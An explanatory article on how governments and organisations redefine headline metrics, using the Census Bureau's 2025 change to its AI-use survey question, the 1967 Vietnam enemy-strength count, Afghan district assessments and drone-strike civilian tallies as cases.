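# How governments and organisations redefine headline metrics to show progress

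## What it means to redefine a headline metric

A headline metric is the single published number by which the public judges progress, such as the unemployment rate for an economy or the length of the waiting list for a health service. Each metric depends on a rule for turning observations into a figure, such as how recently someone must have looked for work to count as unemployed, or when a patient joins and leaves the waiting list. Redefining the metric means changing that rule. The number can then change even if nobody has found a job or had an operation, and a reader who sees only the old and new figures cannot tell how much of the difference reflects real change and how much comes from the new rule.

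Governments, companies and international bodies often redefine headline metrics, and many of the changes are sensible. As work changes, for example, a survey question that suited most firms five years ago may no longer suit them. A redefinition misleads when the number improves more than the thing it measures and people treat the whole improvement as real. The best-documented case is from 1967, when American commanders in Vietnam decided to leave militia out of their count of enemy forces, but the same thing can happen in peacetime and without any intent to deceive.

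### Redefinition and its neighbours

Imagine a city that judges its fire service by one headline metric, the share of emergency calls that a crew reaches within eight minutes. The city redefines the metric if it starts the clock when the engine leaves the station instead of when the caller rings. Reclassification moves cases between a category that counts and one that does not, as when dispatchers begin to log burning dustbins as "minor incidents", which have no time limit. The service games the metric if it sends every address a motorcyclist without a hose, who stops the clock after six minutes and waits for the engine. A dispatcher falsifies the metric by writing down seven minutes when they know the crew took eleven. In an honest revision, the service finds mislaid call records, adds them, and publishes the corrected share beside the old one with the reason for the change.

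Redefining a metric changes the rule for calculating it. This can leave every record true and everyone's behaviour unchanged, so critics may find nothing false. Falsification leaves the rule alone but makes the record untrue, while gaming produces a true record of behaviour that people have changed to suit the metric. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it*, a paper that classifies types of manipulation, gives an example of falsification from Greece. Finance ministry officials told the statistical service that certain interest payments were €45 million instead of the correct €495 million, which made the 2008 deficit look smaller.

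Honest revisions can look like manipulation to anyone who dislikes the result. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June. President Trump questioned the report's accuracy and dismissed the head of the bureau, as the economist Joshua Greenstein recounts on the blog Developing Economics. The bureau had not changed its rule for counting jobs. Statisticians routinely revise monthly job counts because some employers report late.

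### What there is to change

A metric has more movable parts than its one published figure suggests.

- The scope settles who or what enters the count. The European Union's survey of firms' use of technology leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. A rule like that can look drastic and matter little: leaving the same small firms out of American figures on AI use hardly moves the result, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), an analysis by economists at and around that regional branch of the US central bank.
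- A threshold divides success from failure. If one call in ten takes between eight and nine minutes, a limit of nine adds ten points to the fire service's score overnight.
- Category rules decide what a case is. Somebody who works ten hours a week and wants forty is employed under one rule and underemployed under another.
- The denominator is what the count is a share of. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weight each firm by its number of employees and the figure becomes 32%, as the Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports. The economist John Haltiwanger, in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), traces a much-noticed estimate of nearly 80% to the same kind of weighting, in a survey of about 1,000 firms.
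- The time window fixes the period that a figure covers. The Census Bureau asks firms about the last two weeks; a question about the past year would also catch occasional users.
- The formula combines the pieces. The World Bank repeatedly altered the method behind its "Doing Business" ranking of countries within a short period, and Chile fell sharply. Greenstein attributes almost all of the fall to the method, since Chile's regulations had barely changed.
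- Uncertain cases need some treatment. Where nobody noted the crew's arrival time, the fire service can count the call as late, count it as on time or drop it.
- Publication is itself a choice. In 2005, according to press reports cited in *The manipulation of official statistics*, supervisors at the US Justice Department told the head of its statistics bureau to cut findings on how police treated black and Hispanic drivers from a news release. He refused. The department issued no release and put the report online, where journalists did not find it.

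### Splitting a reported change

Write O(t) for the metric at time t under the old rule, N(t) for the metric under the new rule, and s for the moment of the switch. A reader who compares an early date a with a late date b sees N(b) − O(a). That difference splits into three parts:

N(b) − O(a) = [O(s) − O(a)] + [N(s) − O(s)] + [N(b) − N(s)]

The reported change is the sum of the change under the old rule, the jump at the switch, and the change under the new rule. The equation holds because O(s) and N(s) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel.

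An agency can measure the jump, N(s) − O(s), only if it has an overlap period in which it computes the metric by both the old and new rules for the same moment. Without an overlap, the last old reading and the first new reading come from different dates, so the difference between them includes both the jump and any real change between those dates, and the two can't be separated using the published figures alone.

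An overlap between the old and new measures gives the size of the jump at only one date. A broad measure may grow faster than a narrow one, so the same switch a year later could have produced a different jump. A constant-definition series avoids this problem by recalculating the figure for every date under one definition, where the underlying records allow it.

### How many American firms use AI

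The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is an example of this split. The Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions".

In September 2023, 3.7% of firms answered yes to the old question, according to Society Speaks' *AI and Employment* (2026), a repost of a piece by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, reports that the share had reached 10% by September 2025. With the new question, the share was 17.3% in the first survey and 21.8% in the one for late July 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Bureau's data.

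| Part of the change | From | To | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old question | 3.7% (Sept 2023) | 10.0% (Sept 2025) | 6.3 |
| Across the switch | 10.0% (Sept 2025) | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 7.3 |
| Under the new question | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 21.8% (July 2026) | 4.5 |
| Reported change | 3.7% (Sept 2023) | 21.8% (July 2026) | 18.1 |

Of the roughly 12-point rise in reported AI use between autumn 2025 (10%) and the following July (22%), some 7 points came from the new question and between 4 and 5 from later growth in firms' use. (Accounts that put the first new figure at 18% get 8 and 4.) Anyone who compared the two figures without allowing for the new question would conclude that AI use had more than doubled in ten months. A safe comparison uses only figures from the same version of the question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve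 Bank of Minneapolis, gives 22% for the end of July and a rise of 4 points since the start of the year. It does not mention the new wording, but the comparison is sound because both figures use it.

The 7.3 points only approximate the jump, because the old and new measures don't overlap in the public series. The two readings are about two months apart, a period that included a federal government shutdown. The St. Louis Fed puts adoption at about 7% in the first quarter of 2025, so the old measure had been rising by a little under half a point a month. At that pace, nearly one of the 7.3 points would be real growth. But adoption may not have kept rising that fast. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, written in late 2025 using the old figures, estimated that the employment-weighted share had recently fallen by a point, to 11%. The evidence supports only a rough estimate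 of the jump, between 6 and 7.5 points.

A ratio borrowed from another survey proved a poor substitute for the overlap. St. Louis Fed economists could draw on a European survey that records both whether a firm uses AI at all and whether it uses AI in production. Across Europe, the any-purpose share is on average five times the production share. Applied to the American figure for October 2025, the European relationship predicts 45.4% on a broad question, but the Bureau's broad question found 17%, 28 points lower. Part of the reason may be that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question.

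The economists write that the number jumped at the switch because firms were now reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old wording had left out, not because adoption had suddenly surged. In Europe, only about 21% of AI-using firms use AI in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. Several early papers had wrongly treated the old question's low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

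The U.S. Census Bureau announced the change publicly in a notice on 3 December 2025, about two weeks after it began collecting answers to the new question, and described both wordings again in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Ramp, a corporate-card company that publishes its own index of AI use, welcomes the new question in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* but says the Bureau "quietly confirmed" it in a document on question updates. That seems a fair complaint about how prominently the Bureau announced the change, but the Bureau did not conceal it.

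### Goodhart, Campbell and the keeper of the rule

Discussions of bad metrics usually start with Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He was referring to the relation between the money supply and interest rates, which had looked stable until the authorities tried to use it to set policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

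The American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward his law in a 1976 paper on assessing planned social change. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". As one example, he cited a schooling experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors, paid according to their pupils' gains in test scores, taught the answers to the test.

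Both laws mainly describe gaming, in which the rule stays fixed and the people being measured adjust their behaviour to it. Campbell went a little further, also citing police forces that, during President Nixon's drive against crime, recorded fewer offences and reclassified others as less serious. Redefinition involves the party that controls the rule, which neither law dwells on. A ministry that defines a waiting list may also answer to voters for its length. By changing the definition, it can improve the number at almost no cost and from a date it chooses, without any doctor or teacher working differently.

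Gaming also corrupts the underlying data, whereas redefinition often leaves it intact. The Texarkana scores no longer measured what the pupils had learned, and no recalculation could recover that. When the data survives a redefinition, anyone who holds it can compute the figure by the old rule and see the effect of the change.

### Telling a motivated change from an honest one

Motives are rarely on record, so the case for or against a change depends on the circumstances: its timing, its direction, whether those responsible disclosed it, whether they recomputed the earlier figures, and who made the decision. None of these is conclusive alone, as the Census Bureau's question on AI use shows. The timing and direction of that change look suspicious. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo circulated a chart, based on the Bureau's data, in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling.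 About ten weeks later the Bureau changed the question, and the national figure rose sharply. But the Bureau gave notice, had a reason that independent economists find convincing, and fixed a known gap in what the survey covered.

The direction in which a redefinition moves a number is also weak evidence of motive, because even an accurate correction has to move it up or down. Greenstein describes the Obama administration's proposal to raise social security payments in line with a different measure of inflation. Supporters called the measure more accurate, while critics saw a back-door cut because it would have produced smaller yearly increases. Both could have been right. Direction is stronger evidence when nobody can justify the change on measurement grounds. Greenstein's example is the World Bank's revised calculation of China's GDP in 1999, which let China borrow more cheaply. The political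 economist Robert Wade called that change "unexplainable by anything other than political motives".

How much to infer from a missing back series depends on what data the agency holds. A hospital system with a record of every patient can recompute last year's waiting list under this year's rule, so if it refuses, it should explain why. The Census Bureau could not put the broad question retroactively to firms it had surveyed in 2024, but it could have asked both questions for a few weeks. When an agency discloses nothing, outsiders have to test the published figures for signs of a change.

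On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", on the ground that the new term better "captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (the text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). From 19 October the Bureau therefore changed the same survey question to ask firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the former name, as Willison (2026) documents in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The change came from outside the statistical office, for a reason unrelated to measurement. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering yes then slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do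 not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, but stresses that nobody has shown the new name to be the cause. If the "do not know" answers are left out of the denominator, though, the share rises from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether AI use went down or up that fortnight depends on how those answers are treated.

Those who control a rule can also gain by keeping it unchanged. *The manipulation of official statistics* ranks abuses from crude to sophisticated: inventing figures, bending rules while obeying their wording, and setting the standards themselves. It includes defending a bad standard in the last group. Under EU rules, a government's unpaid bills to suppliers do not count as public debt. Statisticians wanted to change this in 2013 but, according to a press account the paper cites, representatives of the national treasuries refused. By 2014, Belgium's unpaid bills had grown from between €1 billion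 and €1.5 billion to more than €5 billion, and the headline debt figure included none of them.

Greenstein would object to sorting motives at all. He argues that every choice of measure reflects values and a theory of the world, and that wealthy democracies and respectable institutions make these choices with politics in mind as much as authoritarian governments do. He is probably right that there is no neutral definition of poverty or debt from which the others depart. But a claim of progress compares figures from two dates, and it needs only the same definition at both. People who disagree about what poverty is can still agree on how much a change of definition moved the figure.

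## Vietnam, 1967: leaving militia out of the count of enemy forces

From 1965 the United States fought a ground war in South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, a southern Communist movement, and North Vietnamese troops. The war had no front line. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant destroying enemy troops faster than they could be replaced, so the number of enemy troops became the headline metric. His own headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), kept the count.

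### The count and the crossover point

Soldiers call such a count an order of battle. It lists an enemy's units, what they consist of and how strong they are. For South Vietnam the list covered people of very different kinds:

- Main and local forces were full-time soldiers in formed units, including the North Vietnamese. Main forces answered to a central or regional command, local forces to a province.
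- Administrative services were the support troops behind them.
- Guerrillas were armed fighters based in villages and hamlets.
- Self-defence forces were village militia, people of all ages and many of them women. The secret self-defence forces were their clandestine counterpart, and the "assault youth" were a further semi-military group.
- Political cadres ran the movement's party and administration.

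MACV's total before the dispute was 294,240. This included 112,760 guerrillas and militia, counted as one group, according to *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968), a memo to the CIA director from George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, an agency history completed in 1997, quotes the military analyst George Allen, who traced the figure for guerrillas and militia to a "guesstimate" that his own team had made in Saigon early in 1962. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who did most to challenge the count, wrote in *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967) that American intelligence did no research on the size of these forces between early 1962 and September 1966.

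In mid-1967 MACV's staff predicted that the war would soon reach a "crossover point", when the enemy would lose troops faster than it could replace them. Total enemy strength should then fall month after month, until the enemy could no longer field an army.

A higher count would have undermined this claim even with the same casualty figures. Suppose the enemy loses 5,000 more people a month than it recruits. At that rate a force of 300,000 lasts five years and a force of 500,000 lasts more than eight. The larger force also has more people in reserve, since the Viet Cong routinely promoted guerrillas into regular units. The published count would also have jumped in the year MACV expected it to start falling. In July Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, objected to Carver that bigger figures would come out just as Westmoreland was asking Washington for more troops.

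### New evidence and an old ceiling

American troops began capturing enemy documents in large numbers in the second half of 1965, and the documents described a much bigger movement. In September 1966 Adams proposed at least doubling MACV's figure for guerrillas and militia. An informal CIA study in January 1967 estimated 304,000, and soon afterwards a captured Viet Cong document surfaced that gave a figure of 330,000 for early 1966.

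Military analysts were also moving towards higher estimates. *Enemy Strengths and Logistical Requirements in SVN*, an intelligence paper of the period, reports that MACV thought its range of 100,000 to 120,000 conservative and had studies under way that might raise it to 200,000 or more. In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, sent Komer one such study, with much higher figures for guerrillas and both kinds of militia, as the historian Edwin Moïse notes in his annotated bibliography of the dispute.

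A CIA paper of May 1967 put the whole organised force at around 500,000: about 115,000 main and local forces, 75,000 to 100,000 support troops, some 200,000 guerrillas and militia, and about 80,000 political personnel. The analysts were correcting an old undercount, and added that they did not mean the movement had suddenly grown. But main and local forces, the one category with good evidence, had grown. The analysts noted that MACV's own list of these forces had risen by 36% since January 1966, from 85,000. Any fall in the total therefore had to come from the categories that nobody had measured properly.

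That summer the intelligence agencies were drafting a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president and his senior advisers. The August draft put total enemy forces at 431,000 to 491,000. A companion estimate of 3 August, *Problems of Viet Cong Recruitment and Morale* (1967), gave figures only for main and local forces, because the agencies had not yet settled new figures for the rest.

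Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the White House national security staff, saw how to publish such a number honestly. He wrote on 18 August that the government would also have to release adjusted figures for past years, so that people could see the new total in perspective. His memo, which Moïse summarises, included a table on the new basis. It showed the self-defence forces falling from 120,000 in December 1964 to 95,000 in July 1967, and the secret self-defence forces from 30,000 to 25,000. The table used the same definition throughout, and it contained good news for MACV, since the militia had shrunk by a fifth. But publishing it would have meant admitting that the old figures had been far too low.

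Two days later General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, proposed another solution, which was to leave both kinds of militia out of the estimate. Including them, he cabled, would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, while the press had a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and he warned that newsmen would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the higher number.

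Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, backed this on 26 August and went further. In Moïse's summary, Sharp insisted that nobody should even mention the militia, because readers would then work out what the new figures would have been with the militia included, which is the comparison that an overlap period makes possible.

A draft MACV study, which Adams cites, put the two militia forces at about 120,000. Subtracting that from Abrams's totals leaves 300,000 to 311,000, close to the figure the press already had. Dropping the militia therefore roughly offset the increases in the other categories that had come from new evidence.

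### The Saigon bargain

The CIA's director, Richard Helms, wanted one agreed set of figures, and in September he sent Carver to Saigon with a delegation to get it. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, had told Allen in July that he personally believed the figure was 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000 because that was "a command position". On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would accept no total above 298,000. He concluded that Westmoreland had in effect ordered a ceiling of 300,000. The next day Komer told him that the estimate must contain no number for the militia, because including one would produce a "politically unacceptable" total of more than 400,000.

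The positions appear in a table attached to the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which defended the agency's conduct.

| Category | Washington's August draft | MACV's position | Agreement in Saigon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
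| Political cadres | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Militia and assault youth | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 |

The parties reached an agreement on 14 September. Ford gives its upper limits as 249,000 for the military force and 85,000 for the cadres, with no number for the militia.

Accounts still differ on why Carver gave way after three days of argument. Adams wrote that a cable from Helms left the delegation no choice, and Komer also said that Helms had told Carver to compromise. The CIA denied in 1975 that any such cable existed. Carver said he suggested the deal to Westmoreland and then told Helms. Helms, asked in 1992, could not recall giving an order, but said Carver already knew his view, which was that the agencies had to agree on figures and it did not matter "a damn" which. Knowing this would have given Carver enough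 reason to compromise without a cable.

In its 1975 statement, the CIA also disputed Adams's charge that the delegation had accepted the military's numbers. It replied that the agreed figure for the military force, 224,000 to 249,000, was within Washington's own August range of 221,000 to 281,000 and above MACV's 213,000. That is correct, and MACV did accept higher figures for support troops and guerrillas. But the dispute was over the total, where the bottom of the agreed range was only 1,000 above MACV's figure and the top was almost 100,000 below the bottom of Washington's range. In return for adding some thousands in two categories, MACV removed 120,000 people from the total by leaving one row of the table without a number.

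### The November estimate

The agencies issued the finished estimate, the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), on 13 November. Its conclusions, which a busy official reads first, listed 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, at most 208,000 in total. Ford puts the previous estimate, from July 1966, at 285,000 to 305,000, although the conclusion of that document, *North Vietnamese Military Potential for Fighting in South Vietnam*, gives 260,000 to 280,000. By either account, enemy forces seemed to have shrunk by at least 50,000 people in sixteen months.

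The totals covered different people, however. The 208,000 omits the administrative services, both kinds of militia, the assault youth and the political cadres. MACV's old count, on which Washington had largely relied, had included support troops, militia and cadres. Put back only the support troops and cadres, at the top of the ranges from Saigon, and the sum is 333,000. That is more than either version of the 1966 total, and it still contains no militia. (Adams complained four days before publication that the draft had no number for the cadres, though the CIA's 1975 table shows one in the final version.)

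The agencies disclosed the change, explaining that their categories differed from those of earlier estimates and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than its military force. They described the militia and wrote that the self-defence forces might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966. In its section on guerrillas, the CIA estimate also admits that earlier figures had been too low.

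The CIA estimate of November 1967 did not give readers a sound basis for judging whether the enemy was growing or shrinking. It had no current figure for the militia, so nobody could add it back to the total. It also had no earlier figures on the new basis. In the introduction, the analysts wrote that they had not tried to reconstruct past strength because the data were too poor, yet a few lines later they concluded that Communist strength had declined over the last year. Ford judges that caveats deep in the text could not outweigh a table of apparently hard numbers at the front.

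In his dissent, Adams described how successive drafts lowered the estimate of support troops and dropped a caveat. The first draft put the number at 75,000 to 100,000. Later drafts had 50,000 to 75,000, then 40,000 to 60,000, then "at least" 35,000 to 40,000, with a note that the number could be considerably higher. Finally someone struck out the note. The words "at least" kept the sentence technically true, as Adams conceded, but obscured what might be tens of thousands of soldiers.

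He found that the narrower count had also affected other calculations. The drafters had estimated the enemy's food needs by counting only regulars and support troops. Food made up 80% of the enemy's daily supply needs, and the people left out, among them full-time cadres, village guerrillas and labourers away from home, might number more than 100,000. An official who used the estimate to judge whether bombing could starve the Viet Cong of supplies would have assumed there were too few people to feed, even without looking at the order of battle.

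The estimate was top secret, so the public did not see even its caveats, only a press briefing. Paul Walsh, a CIA official who saw a draft of the briefing in October, protested to Carver that it would make people think the United States had previously overestimated the guerrillas, when it had in fact underestimated them. He called it one of the greatest "snow jobs" since Potemkin built his village, though in 1975 he sent the agency's lawyers the statement defending the bargain. MACV still announced that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy "sees the strength of his forces steadily declining".

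If the 285,000 was an old published total, the announced fall mixes two definitions, and leaving out the militia accounts for much of it. But Moïse lists a table of retroactive figures from the Defense Intelligence Agency that Westmoreland was using with the press that month, so MACV may have recalculated its starting point without the militia. That would have been the right method in principle, but the estimate had just avoided such a recalculation for lack of reliable data. Moïse calls MACV's graph of past strength under the new definitions "really unbelievable".

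### The count after Tet

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Communist forces attacked towns and bases across South Vietnam. American and South Vietnamese troops beat them back, but officials who had spent the autumn describing a weakening enemy now had to explain the attacks. In Washington, Carver reopened the dispute over the count that he had settled in Saigon. His 20 March memo to Helms contains the fullest comparison of the rival counts. In the CIA column below, the combined figure for support troops and guerrillas is the total minus the other rows.

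| Component | MACV's old count | Agreed in 1967 | CIA estimate for the eve of Tet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 116,552 | 119,000 | 160,000 |
| Administrative services | 25,753 | 35,000–40,000 | 175,000–220,000 with guerrillas |
| Guerrillas | 112,760 with militia | 70,000–90,000 | see row above |
| Self-defence forces | see row above | no figure | 100,000 |
| Political cadres | 39,175 | 75,000–85,000 | 80,000–120,000 |
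| Total | 294,240 | 299,000–334,000 | 515,000–600,000 |

MACV more than doubled its figure for cadres, raised its figure for support troops and removed the militia. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the first two totals make it look as if the force had hardly changed.

The CIA's total was 216,000 to 266,000 higher than the agreed total, and the redefinition explains less than half of the gap. The missing militia account for 100,000. According to a note to Carver's table, another 22,000 belonged to units that had arrived since November, which is real growth. The remaining 94,000 to 144,000 come from higher estimates of groups that both sides agreed to count, so the agreed total also underestimated those groups.

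Carver wrote that most components had declined from their 1966 peak because of losses, except for the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong main forces, so he was not disputing the direction of MACV's figures. A series that used one definition throughout might well have shown the fall that MACV wanted to announce, but from a much higher starting point. Carver blamed the disagreement partly on method and partly on MACV's "desire to maximize the appearance of operational progress" and its reluctance to admit past errors.

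His memo also contains a complaint about subtraction. After Tet, MACV took the entire number of enemy dead that its units had reported and deducted it from its military total, which covered only some of the categories. Nobody had evidence of which components the dead had come from, and the militia suffered losses too. A village militiaman who had never been in the count while he lived could therefore reduce it by one when he died. (Whether all the reported dead were combatants in the first place is a further question, which depends on default rules for classifying bodies.)

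MACV's figure fell by about 21,000 even though it had just added about 20,000 North Vietnamese troops, so MACV must have deducted roughly 41,000. That was a loss of 16% to 18% of the agreed military force of 224,000 to 249,000 in a few weeks, or 7% to 8% of the CIA's total. Carver wanted any deduction spread over the whole movement, whichever estimate of the dead was used. Moïse records that CIA headquarters had already told its Saigon station on 20 February that many of the units that fought at Tet had never been in MACV's January count, so subtracting their losses from that count gave a meaningless result.

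If the count of losses covers the whole movement but the count of total forces covers only part of it, the crossover point, when enemy losses exceed replacements, will seem to come earlier than it does.

### The case for leaving the militia out

MACV's officers had respectable arguments for leaving the militia out. Its members were part-timers and hard to define, and there was little intelligence on them. Colonel Daniel Graham, MACV's chief of estimates, maintained that they had no military significance, and Komer could not see why "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces" belonged in an order of battle. The CIA's 1975 statement supports part of this. It says that an order of battle includes a unit only on strict evidence, such as prisoners or documents from the unit's headquarters, so the count is always too low and out of date, whereas an estimate uses judgement to fill the gaps.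 The agency accepted MACV's narrower view as a reasonable definition of the combat threat, but its own interest was in the whole insurgency, which the American government also had to deal with.

MACV had for years published figures that counted trained infantrymen together with people such as grandmothers who dug traps. Its figure of 112,760 included the militia. Adding such different people together is odd, but the objection became urgent only when better evidence raised the estimate of the militia's size. Adams pointed out that the evidence was thin for every number about the Viet Cong, not only for the militia, and that MACV's own draft figures for the militia, about 100,000 and 20,000, were probably as good as others used in the estimate. On the militia's military importance, Carver himself told the Pentagon in the autumn of 1967 that the Viet Cong "not infrequently" gave these people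 combat tasks.

R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analytical directorate in 1967, defended the bargain as "a highly enlightened formulation". He thought insisting on the higher figure would have been intellectually dishonest, because that figure rested on "spongy" evidence and a complicated method. He was right that the evidence was weak, and nobody in the summer of 1967 could have defended 500,000 to the nearest 50,000. But a wide range would have expressed the uncertainty about 120,000 people better than printing no number for them.

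Carver, too, went back to defending his compromise in later years. He argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks proved that it had lacked the strength to do so and that the agreed figures were "essentially in the right ball park". That argument is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 515,000 to 600,000 that he sent Helms in March 1968. Heavy losses in the Tet attacks could also explain why the enemy did not follow them up.

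The political scientist James Wirtz made the most developed academic defence in *Intelligence to Please?*, a 1991 article. By Moïse's account, Wirtz held that the debate arose because organisations defined an enemy combatant differently, and suggested that Tet showed MACV's estimates of combat forces had been, if anything, too high. Moïse calls the first idea a misunderstanding and the second preposterous. He admits that he is not neutral, having written a book on the subject, but the sworn statements he has collected support him on the first point. Marshall Lynn, who analysed enemy supply units at MACV, stated that superiors ordered him in the late summer of 1967 to lower his estimates. Norman House, who kept the list of enemy ground units for the northern provinces, described pressure not to recognise new ones. Joseph Stumpf, a CIA analyst who went to Saigon that December, found that command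 pressure was forcing down the recruitment figures. Everyone agreed that supply units and ground units should be counted, so a difference over definitions would not explain the pressure to keep those figures down.

There was a reasonable case for a narrower count, but the people who imposed it in August and September 1967 gave other reasons. Abrams cited newsmen, and Komer cited a politically unacceptable total. According to Allen, Graham admitted years later that "of course" he had never believed the figure of 300,000.

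### From the leak to the courtroom

The dispute became public on 19 March 1968, when Neil Sheehan reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had underestimated the enemy's strength before Tet. His source was Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In May 1968 Adams filed a complaint with the CIA's inspector general, who rejected it, and a board of senior officials upheld that decision. Adams resigned in 1973 and published his account, "Vietnam Cover-up: Playing War with Numbers", in *Harper's* in May 1975. Later that year a House committee on intelligence chaired by Otis Pike held hearings on the matter.

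In its defence, the CIA listed eight papers from 1966 to 1968 in which it had told senior officials that the enemy was stronger than MACV's figures showed, or had used higher figures itself. This weakens the version of the scandal in which the generals deceived the president. The president's staff had Ginsburgh's tables in August 1967, and National Security Adviser Walt Rostow warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. Insiders therefore knew about an underestimate that newspaper readers were unaware of.

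CBS missed this distinction in "The Uncounted Enemy", a documentary made with Adams's help and broadcast in January 1982. Moïse credits the programme with establishing that officers had deliberately distorted the figures, but faults it for letting viewers believe that President Johnson was unaware. It also gave little airtime to those who denied any distortion. Westmoreland sued CBS, Adams and others for libel.

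The trial opened in New York in October 1984, and most of the participants testified under oath. Graham, Carver and General Phillip Davidson, who had succeeded McChristian as MACV's intelligence chief, testified for Westmoreland. The defence called Adams, Allen and a Republican congressman who had sat on the Pike committee. In February 1985 it called McChristian and Hawkins, Westmoreland's own former intelligence officers. According to Ford, they testified that the limit of 300,000 was artificial and set for political reasons, and that the true number had almost certainly been much higher. Westmoreland withdrew his suit within days of Hawkins's appearance, before the jury reached a verdict, and CBS paid him nothing. No court ruled on whether MACV had falsified the count, but the case brought out the cables, letters and depositions that historians now work from.

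### Afghanistan and the Islamic State

The American-led command in Afghanistan later dropped an unwelcome metric. For some years it had assessed how many of the country's roughly 400 districts were controlled by the government, controlled by insurgents or contested. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a watchdog that Congress had set up, published the results, which had been getting worse for the government. In 2019 the inspector general reported that the command had stopped making the assessments, saying they were of little use for its commander's decisions. The assessments were partly subjective, as officers had always recognised. Ending them removed the only public series that outsiders could use to follow who held the country, though the command, unlike MACV, did not replace it with a better-looking number.

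In 2015, analysts at Central Command, which directed the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, made a complaint more like Adams's. They alleged that their superiors were rewriting intelligence to make the campaign look more successful. The Pentagon's inspector general largely did not sustain the charge. In a report released in early 2017, his investigators found no falsification and no systematic distortion, though they criticised the management and found that many analysts sincerely believed there was distortion. Analysts had strong suspicions in both cases, but in 1967 the commanders had put their reasons for leaving out the militia in cables.

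## Counting deaths: drone strikes and New York nursing homes

Counting deaths involves establishing how many people died and assigning each of them to a category, such as fighter or civilian, or nursing-home resident or hospital patient. American officials and outside researchers reached similar totals for people killed in US strikes under President Obama, but very different numbers of civilians. New York officials included thousands of nursing-home residents who died of Covid-19 in hospitals in the state's total, but not in its figure for nursing-home deaths.

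### The military-age-male rule

Under Obama, the United States expanded a CIA and military campaign of drone and other strikes on suspected members of al-Qaeda and allied groups in countries where it was not officially at war, chiefly Pakistan and Yemen. Officials defended the campaign as precise, and the public judged that claim by the number of civilians killed. In June 2011 John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" in about a year. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* compares this with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit, which counted between 84 and 193 civilians killed in 2010 and between 52 and 146 in 2011.

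In May 2012, the *New York Times* published a possible explanation for the gap. *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported, citing several administration officials, that the government in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Counterterrorism officials called this simple logic. They argued that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were probably up to no good, and that al-Qaeda was too secretive to give innocent neighbours lifts in trucks full of guns.

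Others in the government disagreed. A senior official had put the civilian toll in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits", which three former senior intelligence officials found impossible to believe. Some officials outside the CIA raised concerns with the White House about how the agency counted deaths. "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," one of them said. Dennis Blair, whom Obama had dismissed as director of national intelligence, said the White House's focus on strikes reminded him of the body counts in Vietnam, though he was criticising the strategy rather than the rule for classifying the dead.

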